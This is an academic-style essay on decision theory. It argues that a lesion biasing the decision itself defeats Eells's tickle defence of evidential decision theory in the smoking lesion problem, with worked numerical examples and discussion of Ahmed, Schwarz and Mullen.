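# The non-screening lesion: an objection to the tickle defence of evidential decision theory

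## The smoking lesion and how the tickle defence answers it

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she is unsure what the world is like. It represents her degrees of belief as probabilities and how much she wants each possible outcome as utilities. It combines the two into an expected value for each act and recommends the act with the highest. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities should be used to calculate expected value.

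Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent performs the act. For an act A, summing over the possible states K:

EDT value of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(A & K)

In the words of Eells (1985), in *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent looks for the act that would be "the best possible evidence" that she will get the good outcomes. Causal decision theory (CDT) asks instead what the act can be expected to bring about. It has several versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys. In David Lewis's, the states K are complete descriptions of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now, and she weights them by their plain probabilities:

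CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

The difference is usually harmless. Studying, for example, is both a sign that a student will pass and a cause of passing. The two theories disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

In the standard example, the smoking lesion, a lesion (a gene, in some tellings) causes lung cancer and, by a separate route, causes people to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent who knows all this would mildly enjoy smoking and very much wants not to get cancer. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a real precedent. After the link between smoking and cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition caused both. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. EDT, read naively, implies that those people should have quit anyway.

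In the post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz writes that almost everyone thinks this advice is wrong. Whether or not the agent has the lesion, smoking gives her pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. Abstaining would hide a piece of bad evidence from her, but it would not remove the lesion. A doctor who had seen her scan and cared only about her interests would tell her to smoke whatever the scan showed, so she has little need to ask.

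### An example with numbers

The figures here are invented for illustration. Half of all people have the lesion, L. Cancer has probability 0.9 for people with L and 0.1 for people without it. The lesion promotes smoking through a desire, D, which has probability 0.9 in people with L and 0.1 in people without it. People who have D smoke with probability 0.8, and people who lack it smoke with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100.

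The first case is an agent who has no idea whether she has D. Of people with the lesion, 73 per cent smoke (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), against 17 per cent of people without it, so about 81 per cent of smokers have the lesion but only about 25 per cent of abstainers do. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.749 if she smokes and 0.296 if she abstains. Under EDT, the expected utility of smoking is −64.9 and that of abstaining is −29.6, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT uses the unconditional probability of cancer, 0.5, for both acts. This gives −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so CDT recommends smoking.

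Once she notices that she has D, her probability of cancer rises to 0.82, since 90 per cent of people with D have the lesion. She learns this before she decides whether to smoke. Among people with D, those with the lesion and those without it smoke at the same rate, so a smoker in that group is no more likely to have the lesion than an abstainer. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.82 whether or not she smokes, and EDT recommends smoking.

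| What the agent knows | P(cancer), smoking | P(cancer), abstaining | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about D | 0.749 | 0.296 | −64.9 | −29.6 |
| She has D | 0.82 | 0.82 | −72 | −82 |
| She lacks D | 0.18 | 0.18 | −8 | −18 |

A fact screens off one thing from another if, once the fact is known, the first thing gives no further evidence about the second. In the example, D screens off smoking from cancer, since P(cancer | smoking & D) = P(cancer | D) = 0.82. This holds even though knowing D doesn't show for certain whether she has the lesion or whether she will smoke (a fifth of people with D abstain). Screening off here requires only that, among people alike with respect to D, the lesion makes no further difference to who smokes.

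### Eells's argument

A tickle, in this literature, is a state the agent can notice in herself, such as an urge to smoke, that carries the information about the lesion. The tickle defence of EDT is the argument that real agents in cases like this have such a state to go on, so that EDT recommends smoking after all. An obvious worry is that not every common cause announces itself with a craving. Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), gave the defence a general form in which the agent's own beliefs and desires do the work:

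1. A common cause leads a rational agent to perform an act only by way of her beliefs and desires.
2. The agent believes that the cause works in this way.
3. She knows what her relevant beliefs and desires are.
4. Her act therefore gives her no further evidence about the cause, or about the cause's other effects.

Eells explicitly assumes that the cause moves a rational person "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the "symptomatic" act, the one that indicates the cause, comes out best when he weighs his options rationally (p. 139 of the book, quoted in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). A critic can deny this assumption. The case for it is that beliefs and desires determine choices in decision theory, so the cause can influence a choice only through them. A critic might reply that the cause could also change the rule by which the agent chooses.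 Eells answers that the agent will take any such influence to be negligible compared with her training and whatever else made her rational (p. 147, quoted in Khan 2023, *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*).

The tickle defence needs a separate premise stating what the agent believes about the cause, because EDT uses her probabilities. If the lesion in fact bypassed her desires but she was sure that it did not, EDT would still recommend smoking.

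Khan sets out the derivation. Let T be a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion L can affect smoking, S, only through what T describes, then

P(S | T & L) = P(S | T & not-L)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so it also holds that

P(L | T & S) = P(L | T & not-S)

Since she knows T, her smoking does not raise the probability that she has the lesion. To reach the same conclusion about cancer, the defence also needs smoking and cancer to be independent given the presence or absence of the lesion. Philosophers call this pattern a conjunctive fork. Eells relied on it in 1982, but in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober defended EDT without it, so that the defence would rest on assumptions about rational deliberation and not on a view of causality.

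The four-line version leaves out a further condition. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that, strictly speaking, the agent's self-knowledge screens off her choice, whereas the formula for EDT concerns her act. People sometimes choose one thing and do another. The defence needs such slips to be symmetric. Roughly, given her beliefs and desires, she must be as likely to choose to abstain but smoke as to choose to smoke but abstain, both with the lesion and without it. Armendt doubts that rationality requires anyone to believe this.

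Eells's argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose she gives the million a probability of 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Huttegger calculates that EDT then values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. CDT instead recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 whether or not the opaque box is empty.

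But whatever allowed the predictor to foresee her choice presumably worked through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, the probability of the million is the same whichever act she performs, and EDT also favours taking both. Eells welcomed this result because it meant that EDT could match CDT's recommendations without using causal notions in its formula. It is less welcome to philosophers such as Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as supporters of taking one box. Intuitions are notoriously split about Newcomb's problem but not about the lesion. An evidentialist who wants to smoke *and* take one box cannot accept all of Eells's argument.

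### Agents who do not know their own desires

The premise about self-knowledge is demanding. David Lewis granted in 1981 that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also be useful to a person who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires", a phrase Huttegger quotes. Huttegger replies that any ideal theory is open to this complaint. CDT, for example, requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship, which may also be more than she can manage.

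Schwarz goes further, arguing that EDT requires an agent to choose the act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and that she could do this reliably while knowing nothing about them. Schwarz describes a lesion that produces a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. The agent lacks the lesion and likes smoking only a little, but cannot tell by introspection which group she belongs to. If she abstains, she can be confident that she is healthy, so EDT recommends abstaining. This looks like the same bad advice as in the original case. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, though I find it hard to identify an incoherence in it.

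Eells's answer for agents with poor introspection is the metatickle, which is the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, including what she learns of them while deliberating. Suppose she does not know whether she has D. She runs the calculation in the first row of the table and leans towards abstaining. This leaning came from her beliefs and desires, so it is evidence about them that she can use before she acts. She then asks how much further evidence actually abstaining would add. If it would add very little, the pleasure of smoking outweighs it and she leans towards smoking instead. The new leaning is also evidence, so she repeats the process. Howard Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), describes this as continuing until her probabilities, valuations and inclinations all hold steady. Eells maintained that by then the act would give her no further evidence about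 anything it does not cause. Sobel granted this for the sake of argument but denied that such deliberation would always end in the right act.

The metatickle helps only if the agent learns from her leaning about the desires behind it. If she learns only that she will probably abstain, her overall probability of cancer falls, but the two figures that EDT uses stay at 0.749 and 0.296, so EDT still recommends abstaining. Schwarz similarly argues that smoking would still be bad news for an agent who is fairly confident that she will smoke, and that if she were certain of it, she would already have made up her mind.

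Even granting that it does, Brian Skyrms showed in 1982 that deliberation can stall. In Skyrms's model, the agent grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value, and the evidential gap between the acts closes as she nears certainty about what she will do. The model concerns Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to the lesion. With the numbers above, smoking has the higher expected value only if it raises her probability of cancer by less than 0.1. An undecided agent starts with a gap of about 0.45 and moves towards abstaining. The gap narrows until it reaches 0.1, where the two acts tie and she stops, nearly sure that she will abstain but not fully decided. Had she started out almost certain that she would smoke, she would have ended up smoking. Eells replied in 1984 that an agent under pressure to act will not stay undecided. Huttegger objects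 that this pressure is not part of her preferences, so Eells's reply amounts to a new decision theory. Huttegger instead lets the gap close as deliberation continues, whichever act she is leaning towards. At the tie, her act is still correlated with the lesion, so she has more to learn and no reason to stop deliberating. Further deliberation takes the gap below 0.1, and she ends up certain that she will smoke (or, in Newcomb's problem, that she will take both boxes). Khan finds that this repair does not give a settled answer in problems where each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. Huttegger also accepts that it can fail in Newcomb's problem itself, if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could learn by deliberating.

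## The objection: a lesion that acts on the decision itself

Suppose the agent knows all her relevant beliefs and desires and how strong each one is. The tickle defence still needs Eells's premise that a common cause leads a rational agent to act only through her beliefs and desires. A critic can deny that premise and suppose that the lesion acts on the decision itself.

The usual story doesn't rule out a lesion that acts on the decision itself. The Alignment Forum page *Smoking Lesion* describes a lesion that "tends to cause both smoking and cancer", but doesn't specify the mechanism. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, thinks an urge to smoke is the most plausible mechanism. But Schwarz also holds that the case needn't be realistic, because EDT is in trouble if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it gives clearly bad advice.

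In the earlier notation, where T describes all the agent's beliefs and desires, the critic supposes that

P(S | T & L) > P(S | T & not-L)

and it follows, so long as T leaves her unsure whether she has the lesion, that

P(L | T & S) > P(L | T & not-S)

A lesion of this kind is non-screening, meaning it stays correlated with smoking even after the agent knows all her beliefs and desires. The objection arises as long as she thinks it likely enough that the lesion works this way.

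### Four places where a lesion could act

A lesion could influence smoking at any of these points:

- **A desire the agent notices.** She feels the craving, infers that she probably has the lesion, and learns nothing more by smoking.
- **A desire whose presence or strength she cannot tell.** The lesion still works through what she wants, but she lacks the information that would screen off her act.
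- **The step from known beliefs and desires to a decision.** Two people want the same things equally strongly, believe the same things and know all this about themselves. The one with the lesion is more likely to decide to smoke. Perhaps the lesion weakens her resolve, or changes the rule by which she decides.
- **The step from decision to behaviour.** She decides to abstain and finds herself lighting a cigarette anyway.

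The tickle defence clearly covers only the case where the agent notices the desire. Eells can appeal to the metatickle for hidden desires, with the difficulties already described. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that when behaviour departs from the decision, the agent never chose the behaviour. A lesion that acts on the decision is harder to deal with, because the agent has no further desire to discover and the lesion seems to influence her choice.

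We can't tell from statistics about who smokes which of these mechanisms is at work. Suppose that, among people who have the desire D, 90 per cent of those with the lesion smoke and 50 per cent of those without it do. One explanation is that D is strong in everyone with the lesion and weak in everyone without it, but people can't tell a strong D from a weak one. An agent who learned the strength of her D would then know whether she had the lesion, and smoking would give her no further evidence about it. Another explanation is that D is equally strong in both groups and the lesion acts directly on the decision. In that case, introspecting on D wouldn't help her find out whether she had the lesion.

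A defender of EDT could reply that anything able to tip a decision must be a difference in desire. But if "desire" covers every influence on a decision, Eells's premise about how the common cause works becomes true by definition, and the premise that a rational agent knows her desires becomes much harder to believe. She would need to know about every influence on her decisions, whether or not it felt like wanting anything.

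### The example with a lesion that acts on the decision

As before, 90 per cent of people with D have the lesion. The agent knows that she has D and how strong it is. But now, among people with exactly her beliefs and desires, 90 per cent of those with the lesion decide to smoke, compared with 50 per cent of those without it.

Of 1,000 such people, 900 have the lesion and 810 of those smoke. Of the 100 who lack it, 50 smoke. So 810 of the 860 smokers have the lesion (0.94), but only 90 of the 140 abstainers do (0.64). Her probability of cancer is 0.853 if she smokes and 0.614 if she abstains. Under EDT, smoking is worth about −75.3 and abstaining about −61.4, so EDT recommends abstaining even though she knows she has D. For both options, CDT uses the probability of cancer she assigns before acting, 0.82. Smoking is then worth −72 and abstaining −82, so CDT recommends smoking, as before.

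The size of the lesion's influence matters. In this table, the smoking rate among people with the lesion stays at 90 per cent while the rate among the others varies:

| Smoking rate without the lesion | P(lesion), smoking | P(lesion), abstaining | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | −72 | −82 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.82 | −72.8 | −75.5 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.64 | −75.3 | −61.4 |

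EDT switches to abstaining once the rate without the lesion falls below about 76 per cent. Eells claims that a rational agent will take any influence on her way of deciding to be negligible, but the tickle defence doesn't always need a claim that strong. With these stakes, the influence can be noticeable and EDT will still recommend smoking. If cancer were ten times worse, though, a much smaller influence would be enough to change the recommendation.

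She also doesn't have to be sure of the mechanism. Suppose she gives some probability to the hypothesis that the lesion tips decisions, so that 90 per cent of people with it smoke, against 50 per cent of people without it. She gives the remaining probability to the hypothesis that 90 per cent of both groups smoke. EDT recommends abstaining once her probability for the first hypothesis passes about 0.35.

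A defender might ask why the agent should apply these frequencies to herself. Most smokers don't calculate expected values, and she may think that someone who follows EDT is less open to the lesion's influence than they are. That would be a fair reply if the frequencies came from a survey of the general public, but the critic can restrict the survey to people who have D, know it and accept EDT. Suppose that 40 per cent of those with the lesion and 1 per cent of those without it decide to smoke. Under EDT, smoking is then worth −79.8 and abstaining −77.6, so EDT recommends abstaining. Nearly two thirds of these people do abstain, which is consistent with their accepting the theory. The example does require that an agent who accepts EDT isn't certain she will decide as it recommends. If she were certain, her probability of smoking would be zero, and smoking could not be evidence of anything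 for her.

### Van Fraassen's prisoners

The best-known example of an influence that bypasses beliefs and desires concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners, held apart, must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing gives each prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does. But if they are so alike that each treats her own choice as strong evidence of the other's, EDT recommends silence, because staying silent probably means serving one year and confessing probably means serving four.

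Jeffrey proposed revising EDT to avoid this result. The agent should look for a ratifiable act, one that still looks best when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. Suppose she has decided to confess. Her decision is already evidence of what the other prisoner has probably decided, and whether she carries it out gives her no further evidence about that. Confessing then looks better than silence, so it is ratifiable.

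Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which this reasoning fails, and Jeffrey reported it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983, p. 20). In this variant, whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after she has decided to is likely to affect the other in the same way. Even if she has decided to confess, her staying silent would indicate that the other prisoner had stayed silent too. Her expected sentence is again about one year if she stays silent and about four if she confesses. Knowing her decision doesn't screen off her behaviour from the other prisoner's, and Jeffrey accepted that the revision fails here.

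Van Fraassen's influence acts between decision and behaviour, so it models a lesion that makes people smoke despite having decided not to, but not yet one that acts on the decision itself. Sobel also doubts, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, that the variant is plausible. A prisoner might have a stroke on the way to confess, or someone might slip her a truth drug after she had decided to stay silent, but why would she think this would happen to her if and only if it happened to the other prisoner? Changing her mind doesn't count, because the supposition is about her final decision. Sobel still thinks the mere possibility of the case is enough to refute Jeffrey's revision. A lesion is easier to believe in than matching strokes, since one lesion could plausibly cause both cancer and lapses of self-control.

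### Sobel's popcorn problem

In Sobel's own example, the hidden influence works earlier. A cinemagoer very much wants popcorn but has decided not to go to the lobby because she is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn to buy. She thinks she is highly suggestible, and is nearly sure that she will change her mind and go if and only if the signal influences her. Her going would therefore be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn, so under EDT she should go. Under CDT she should stay in her seat, because she is nearly sure there is nothing to buy and a wasted trip is the worst outcome.

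The signal resembles a lesion that acts on the decision much more closely than van Fraassen's influence does. The agent can't notice it, and it works by changing her mind. Her craving for popcorn can't serve as the tickle, because she has it whether or not the signal is flashing. Sobel doesn't specify whether the signal strengthens that craving without her realising it or leaves her desires alone and alters what she decides. On the first reading, she doesn't know how strong her desire is. On the second, the example has the structure the critic of Eells needs.

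But Sobel's argument against Eells doesn't depend on which reading is right. Sobel grants that deliberation would eventually make her act independent of whether there is popcorn, but EDT initially favours going. As she leans towards going, she becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. By the time her act gives her no further evidence about the popcorn, she is nearly sure that there is popcorn whatever she does. Going therefore still looks best, and she makes a pointless trip even though screening off has succeeded.

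This can happen because neither option is dominant, that is, better whatever the facts are. Going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there isn't, so the recommendation depends on how confident she is that there is popcorn. In the lesion case, smoking is dominant because it adds 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion. Once her act is independent of the lesion, EDT recommends smoking whatever probability she gives to having it. Sobel's result is therefore a separate objection to Eells's general claim that EDT and CDT agree, and it doesn't affect the tickle defence of smoking. The result doesn't require a subliminal signal either, because, as Sobel notes, a manager who reliably predicted demand and stocked popcorn accordingly could give the cinemagoer the same probabilities.

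### Whether such agents are too irrational to matter

Lewis's complaint about the tickle defence covered more than poor self-knowledge. In the passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis also counts a person as only partly rational if his choices are "influenced by something besides his beliefs and desires", which would include a lesion that acts on the decision.

Huttegger's reply that CDT also idealises its agents assumes that we should compare the best version of each theory and ask which is the better guide. On this view, whether actual people can follow that guide is a separate question. Huttegger adds that an agent can be guided by a decision theory only if she can supply it with her beliefs and desires, so it is reasonable to assume that she has access to them. This access can be unconscious, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out about game theory. If a person can have beliefs she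 couldn't put into words, she can also have beliefs about those beliefs that she couldn't put into words.

This reply is fairly persuasive when the problem is that an agent doesn't know her own desires. It is much weaker against a lesion that acts on the decision itself, because that agent already knows her beliefs and desires and calculates correctly, which is all the theory requires. The bad advice comes from her belief about what else affects her decisions, and that belief could be well supported, for example by a careful medical study. Huttegger accepts that believing one's choices have hidden influences is not, on the face of it, irrational. CDT gives the same agent the right advice without assuming the influence away, so it needs the idealisation less than EDT does.

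Armendt makes a similar point with another example. An otherwise excellent decision-maker believes that, in a random 1 per cent of her problems, space aliens influence the intention she forms at the end of deliberation. She can't detect this beforehand, so even in the other 99 per cent she never knows that her choice depends only on her beliefs and desires. Armendt thinks it would be absurd to conclude that decision theory doesn't apply to her. The example shows that a sensible agent can fail to satisfy Eells's premise, but it doesn't show that EDT recommends badly in her case, because the aliens' interference isn't linked to anything she cares about. Even if the aliens pushed only people with the lesion towards smoking, a 1 per cent chance of this would barely affect the calculation. In the original example, where people with D otherwise smoke at a rate of 80 per cent, cancer would have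 to be about 110 times worse before EDT recommended abstaining.

Eells and Sober defend a stricter limit on the theory's scope. They were discussing slips between choice and act, but their argument carries over to influences on the choice. They argue that an agent who thinks her act will match the correlation however she deliberates shouldn't treat her problem as one of rational decision. When the outside influence is only partial, they hold that EDT does worse than CDT only to the extent that standards of rational decision are inappropriate. Armendt agrees about the extreme case, since there is little point in deliberating about an inevitable act. But an influence can mislead EDT without coming close to making the act inevitable, and Armendt doubts that decision theory becomes less appropriate in proportion to the influence. Even if it did, EDT would still give bad advice in problems where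 it makes considerable sense to ask for advice. The survey of people who accept EDT describes such a problem, since 60 per cent of those with the lesion, and 99 per cent of those without it, decide as the theory recommends.

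## Ahmed's reply: what the lesion produces is not a choice

In the smoking case, the counterpart of van Fraassen's influence, which acts after a prisoner has decided, is a lesion that affects whether a person's intention becomes behaviour. Ahmed discusses this version in his defence of EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), in a footnote to the section on the tickle defence (p. 92, n. 12). According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed argues that an agent who may have such a lesion doesn't really choose between smoking and not smoking. Her options are more like trying to smoke and not trying. Smoking may be evidence of the lesion, but trying to smoke isn't, so EDT recommends trying. This seems right to Schwarz, who rejects EDT.

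Ahmed's reply keeps EDT's formula but applies it to tryings, meaning what the agent settles on doing, rather than to the bodily behaviour that follows. If trying is independent of the lesion given what she knows about herself, her risk of cancer is the same whether or not she tries. This also answers Armendt's worry about slips between choice and act. It doesn't matter if slips are more common in one direction than the other, because EDT no longer treats the bodily act as what she chooses.

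### Why abstaining might not be an option

There is a reason to redescribe the options that doesn't depend on wanting to rescue EDT. In the doctoral thesis *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) imagines two levers that each deliver $100 when pulled. Lever b has an even chance of jamming, in which case the agent can't pull it. Obviously she should go for lever a. Yet if her options are pulling a and pulling b, they have the same expected value, because each value is calculated on the assumption that she pulls the lever, which leaves out her doubts about whether she can. Even a 1 per cent chance of jamming would matter, so Mullen concludes that an act is an option only if the agent is certain she can do it.

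An agent who thinks a lesion might make her smoke against her will can't be certain that she can abstain. When EDT assigns a value to abstaining, it assumes that she succeeds, just as it assumed that lever b would move.

Mullen distinguishes decisions, tryings and outer actions. Suppose someone secretly straps down Benny's arm and asks him to raise it. Benny decides to raise it and his muscles contract, which counts as trying, but his arm doesn't move. Mullen argues that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. For someone who always tries to do what she decides, this gives the same results as treating tryings as the options, as Ahmed does. Mullen admits that the view does "violence to our ordinary ways of speaking", since we normally call actions rational or irrational, and smoking would no longer strictly be something a person could choose.

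### Two lesions with the same smoking rates

In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 people with the desire D have the lesion. Of those 900, 90 per cent smoke, compared with 50 per cent of the other 100. At least two mechanisms could produce these rates.

An overriding lesion acts on behaviour. Half the people with the lesion and half of those without it try to smoke, and everyone who tries succeeds. Among those who don't try, 80 per cent of the people with the lesion smoke anyway, and nobody without it does. So of the 900 people with the lesion, 450 smoke because they tried to and 360 smoke without trying, a total of 810.

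Smoking is still bad news here, since 94 per cent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 64 per cent of abstainers. But 90 per cent of people have it whether or not they try to smoke, so the probability of cancer is 0.82 in both cases. Trying is worth 10 − 82 = −72. Someone who doesn't try still has a 72 per cent chance of smoking, so not trying is worth 7.2 − 82 = −74.8. EDT therefore recommends trying, and would still do so if cancer were a hundred times worse.

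She might still worry about what she would find out. If she doesn't try and then lights up, she will know that she has the lesion. If she doesn't light up, her probability of having it will fall to 0.64. But on average her probability stays at 0.9, so she can't expect good news from not trying.

A biasing lesion directly affects whether people try to smoke. Among people with the same known beliefs and desires, 90 per cent of those with the lesion try to smoke, compared with 50 per cent of those without it. Everyone who tries to smoke succeeds, and nobody smokes without trying, so trying is exactly as good a sign of the lesion as smoking is. Trying is worth −75.3 and not trying is worth −61.4, so EDT recommends not trying.

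Ahmed's reply therefore works against an overriding lesion but not a biasing one. To extend it, a defender of EDT would need the stronger claim that trying isn't a choice when the lesion biases it. Schwarz doesn't attribute that claim to Ahmed. On Schwarz's account, Ahmed's footnote concerns only the step from intention to behaviour.

### Total control and partial bias

The stronger claim is most plausible when the lesion completely controls the decision. According to Mullen, someone could be unable to make a decision because a demon is ready to strike her down just as she is about to make it, or because she finds the act too abhorrent to decide on. Mullen also suggests that a person addicted to smoking might be unable to decide to stop.

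Suppose that the lesion has this last effect on 80 per cent of the people who have it, so that they can only decide to smoke. Everyone else decides freely, and half of them decide to smoke. The smoking rates are again 90 per cent with the lesion and 50 per cent without it. If the people under the lesion's control make no choice, only 280 of the 1,000 people make one, 180 with the lesion and 100 without. Of the 140 who choose to smoke, 90 have the lesion, and so do 90 of the 140 who choose to abstain, so the choice is no evidence about the lesion. The probability of cancer is 0.614 either way, and EDT values choosing to smoke at −51.4 and choosing to abstain at −61.4.

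| How the lesion works | Options compared | Value of the option favouring smoking | Value of the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides behaviour | Trying, not trying | −72 | −74.8 |
| Biases trying | Trying, not trying | −75.3 | −61.4 |
| Controls some people's decisions completely | Free choices only | −51.4 | −61.4 |

This works even if the agent doesn't know whether she is free. If she isn't, no advice could have helped her. Mullen similarly holds that if someone can't decide on her best option, there is nothing she ought to do. For a person who is unsure whether she can make a decision, Mullen proposes the conditional option that she would decide on the act if she were able to. An agent who fears that the lesion controls her could likewise settle what she would decide if it didn't control her.

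Unlike the overriding lesion, a biasing lesion leaves everyone who has it able to decide to abstain, and 10 per cent do. Someone who turns down dessert nine times out of ten is still able to order it. By Mullen's criterion, deciding to smoke and deciding to abstain would both be options for the agent, because she could be certain that she can decide either way. The criterion therefore supports the critic here, although it supports Ahmed in the case of the overriding lesion.

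A defender could suggest that the lesion occasionally controls the agent completely, and that this only looks like bias. As the example shows, the statistics are consistent with this. But the critic can stipulate that the lesion adds a little weight towards smoking in every deliberation and never removes the agent's ability to abstain.

It also doesn't help to say that the agent's real option is only the part of the decision that she controls. She can settle on smoking or on abstaining, but the lesion affects which. If there is some earlier mental act, such as trying to decide, the critic can suppose that the lesion affects that as well. And if we trace the option all the way back to her beliefs and desires, there is no choice left to evaluate.

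### Whether a caused decision can be a choice

The defender can't deny that a biased decision is a choice merely because something outside the agent caused it, since that would rule out far too many choices. In the original story, the lesion causes smoking through a desire, and the tickle defence treats the resulting decision as a choice.

This position would be especially awkward for Ahmed, because some of his main arguments against CDT depend on determined choices. Weirich (2015) describes one of them, Betting on the Past, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book. Alice must take one of two bets on a proposition P, that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends Bet 1, which leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether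 or not P is true. EDT recommends Bet 2, because taking it shows that P is true and that she wins $1, whereas taking Bet 1 shows that P is false and that she loses $1. Alice is highly confident that her choice is both free and determined. If determined decisions weren't choices, neither theory could get the case wrong. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, explicitly assumes that the agent in these cases believes it makes sense to ask what she should do even in a deterministic world.

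A better line separates causes that work through the agent's reasons from causes that bypass them. A lesion that creates a desire gives her a reason to smoke. An overriding lesion bypasses her reasons completely. A biasing lesion falls in between. The agent still weighs the pleasure of smoking against its drawbacks, and would presumably abstain if a cigarette cost a month's wages, but she gives in more often than someone with the same reasons and no lesion. Tiredness and hunger plausibly do this to people all the time. If that much interference meant that they weren't choosing, decision theory would apply to little of what people do.

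### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

The forum post *Counterfactuals* compares a smoking lesion perfectly correlated with smoking and cancer to a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Anyone who smokes or takes both boxes gets a small gain and a big loss. In the post, the lesion is outside the core of the brain and acts by sending hormones, but the pattern of correlations and payoffs is much the same in both problems.

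It is risky for Ahmed to claim that a biased trying isn't a choice, because in Newcomb's problem, too, the agent's decision is correlated with something settled beforehand. If that correlation stops the decision from being a choice, nobody chooses one box or two, and EDT can't recommend either. Weirich reports that Ahmed endorses taking one box because people who do so end up richer on average. Schwarz notes that Ahmed also accepts some realistic prisoner's dilemmas as Newcomb problems in which EDT recommends cooperating.

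Both verdicts require a correlation between the agent's choice and something beyond her control that persists even when she knows her own beliefs and desires. Otherwise Eells's argument would apply and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The remaining correlation can be tiny. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, EDT recommends taking one box if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with taking both. But some correlation must remain, and the critic of the tickle defence asks only for the same in the lesion case. Ahmed can't easily accept that such a correlation is compatible with choice in one problem and deny it in the other.

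Ahmed also cannot rely on Ramsey's thesis, the claim that while an agent is choosing, her present choice gives her no evidence about the past. He rejects it, and Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, agrees that it is implausible.

A defender might still say that the cases differ because the predictor has studied how the agent reasons, so her decision expresses her own way of thinking, whereas the lesion interferes with it. This is plausible for a lesion that appeared last week, but much less so for a gene that has shaped how she makes decisions since birth. The predictor could even base the prediction on that gene. The simplest consistent position for someone who takes one box is to treat the biasing lesion the same way and abstain from smoking. But then she can no longer answer the objection by saying that EDT recommends smoking.

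### Ahmed's arguments about unknown desires

The tickle defence also assumes that the agent knows her own desires. Ahmed defends this assumption by suggesting, citing Horwich, that an agent without full information about her probabilities and utilities couldn't apply the rules of decision theory. Schwarz denies this, and Ahmed's own view of the mind seems to allow for agents who follow EDT without knowing their desires. In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz quotes Ahmed's suggestion that beliefs and desires are best understood as "a complicated amalgam of preferences". The axioms Ahmed uses constrain how those preferences fit together, but Schwarz points out that they don't require the agent to know which beliefs and desires the preferences amount to.

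Ahmed also suggests (pp. 104f.) that an agent who doesn't know about her desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating. As she settles on smoking, she grows confident that she will smoke, and she might infer the desire from this confidence before she acts. Schwarz again replies that smoking stays bad news until she is certain that she will smoke. By then EDT can no longer compare smoking with abstaining, because the value of abstaining depends on P(cancer | abstaining), which is undefined when abstaining has probability zero.

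A more unusual argument (pp. 96–99) is meant to require less self-knowledge. Suppose for contradiction that EDT recommends abstaining. The agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains it will be for this reason. If she abstains, she learns only that she did so because smoking was worse news. That may show that she is inclined to follow EDT, but it is not evidence about the lesion. So smoking was not worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

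Schwarz isn't sure how the reasoning is meant to work. Against a biasing lesion, it fails at the step from the agent's reason for abstaining to the conclusion that she learns nothing about the lesion. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the people who accept EDT have the lesion, and 60 per cent of those with it abstain, compared with 99 per cent of those without it. Even if all the abstainers abstain because smoking is bad news, only about 85 per cent of them have the lesion, because people without it act on that reason more often. So an agent can know exactly why she abstained and still learn something about the lesion from the fact that she acted on that reason.

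### Schwarz's revised lesion

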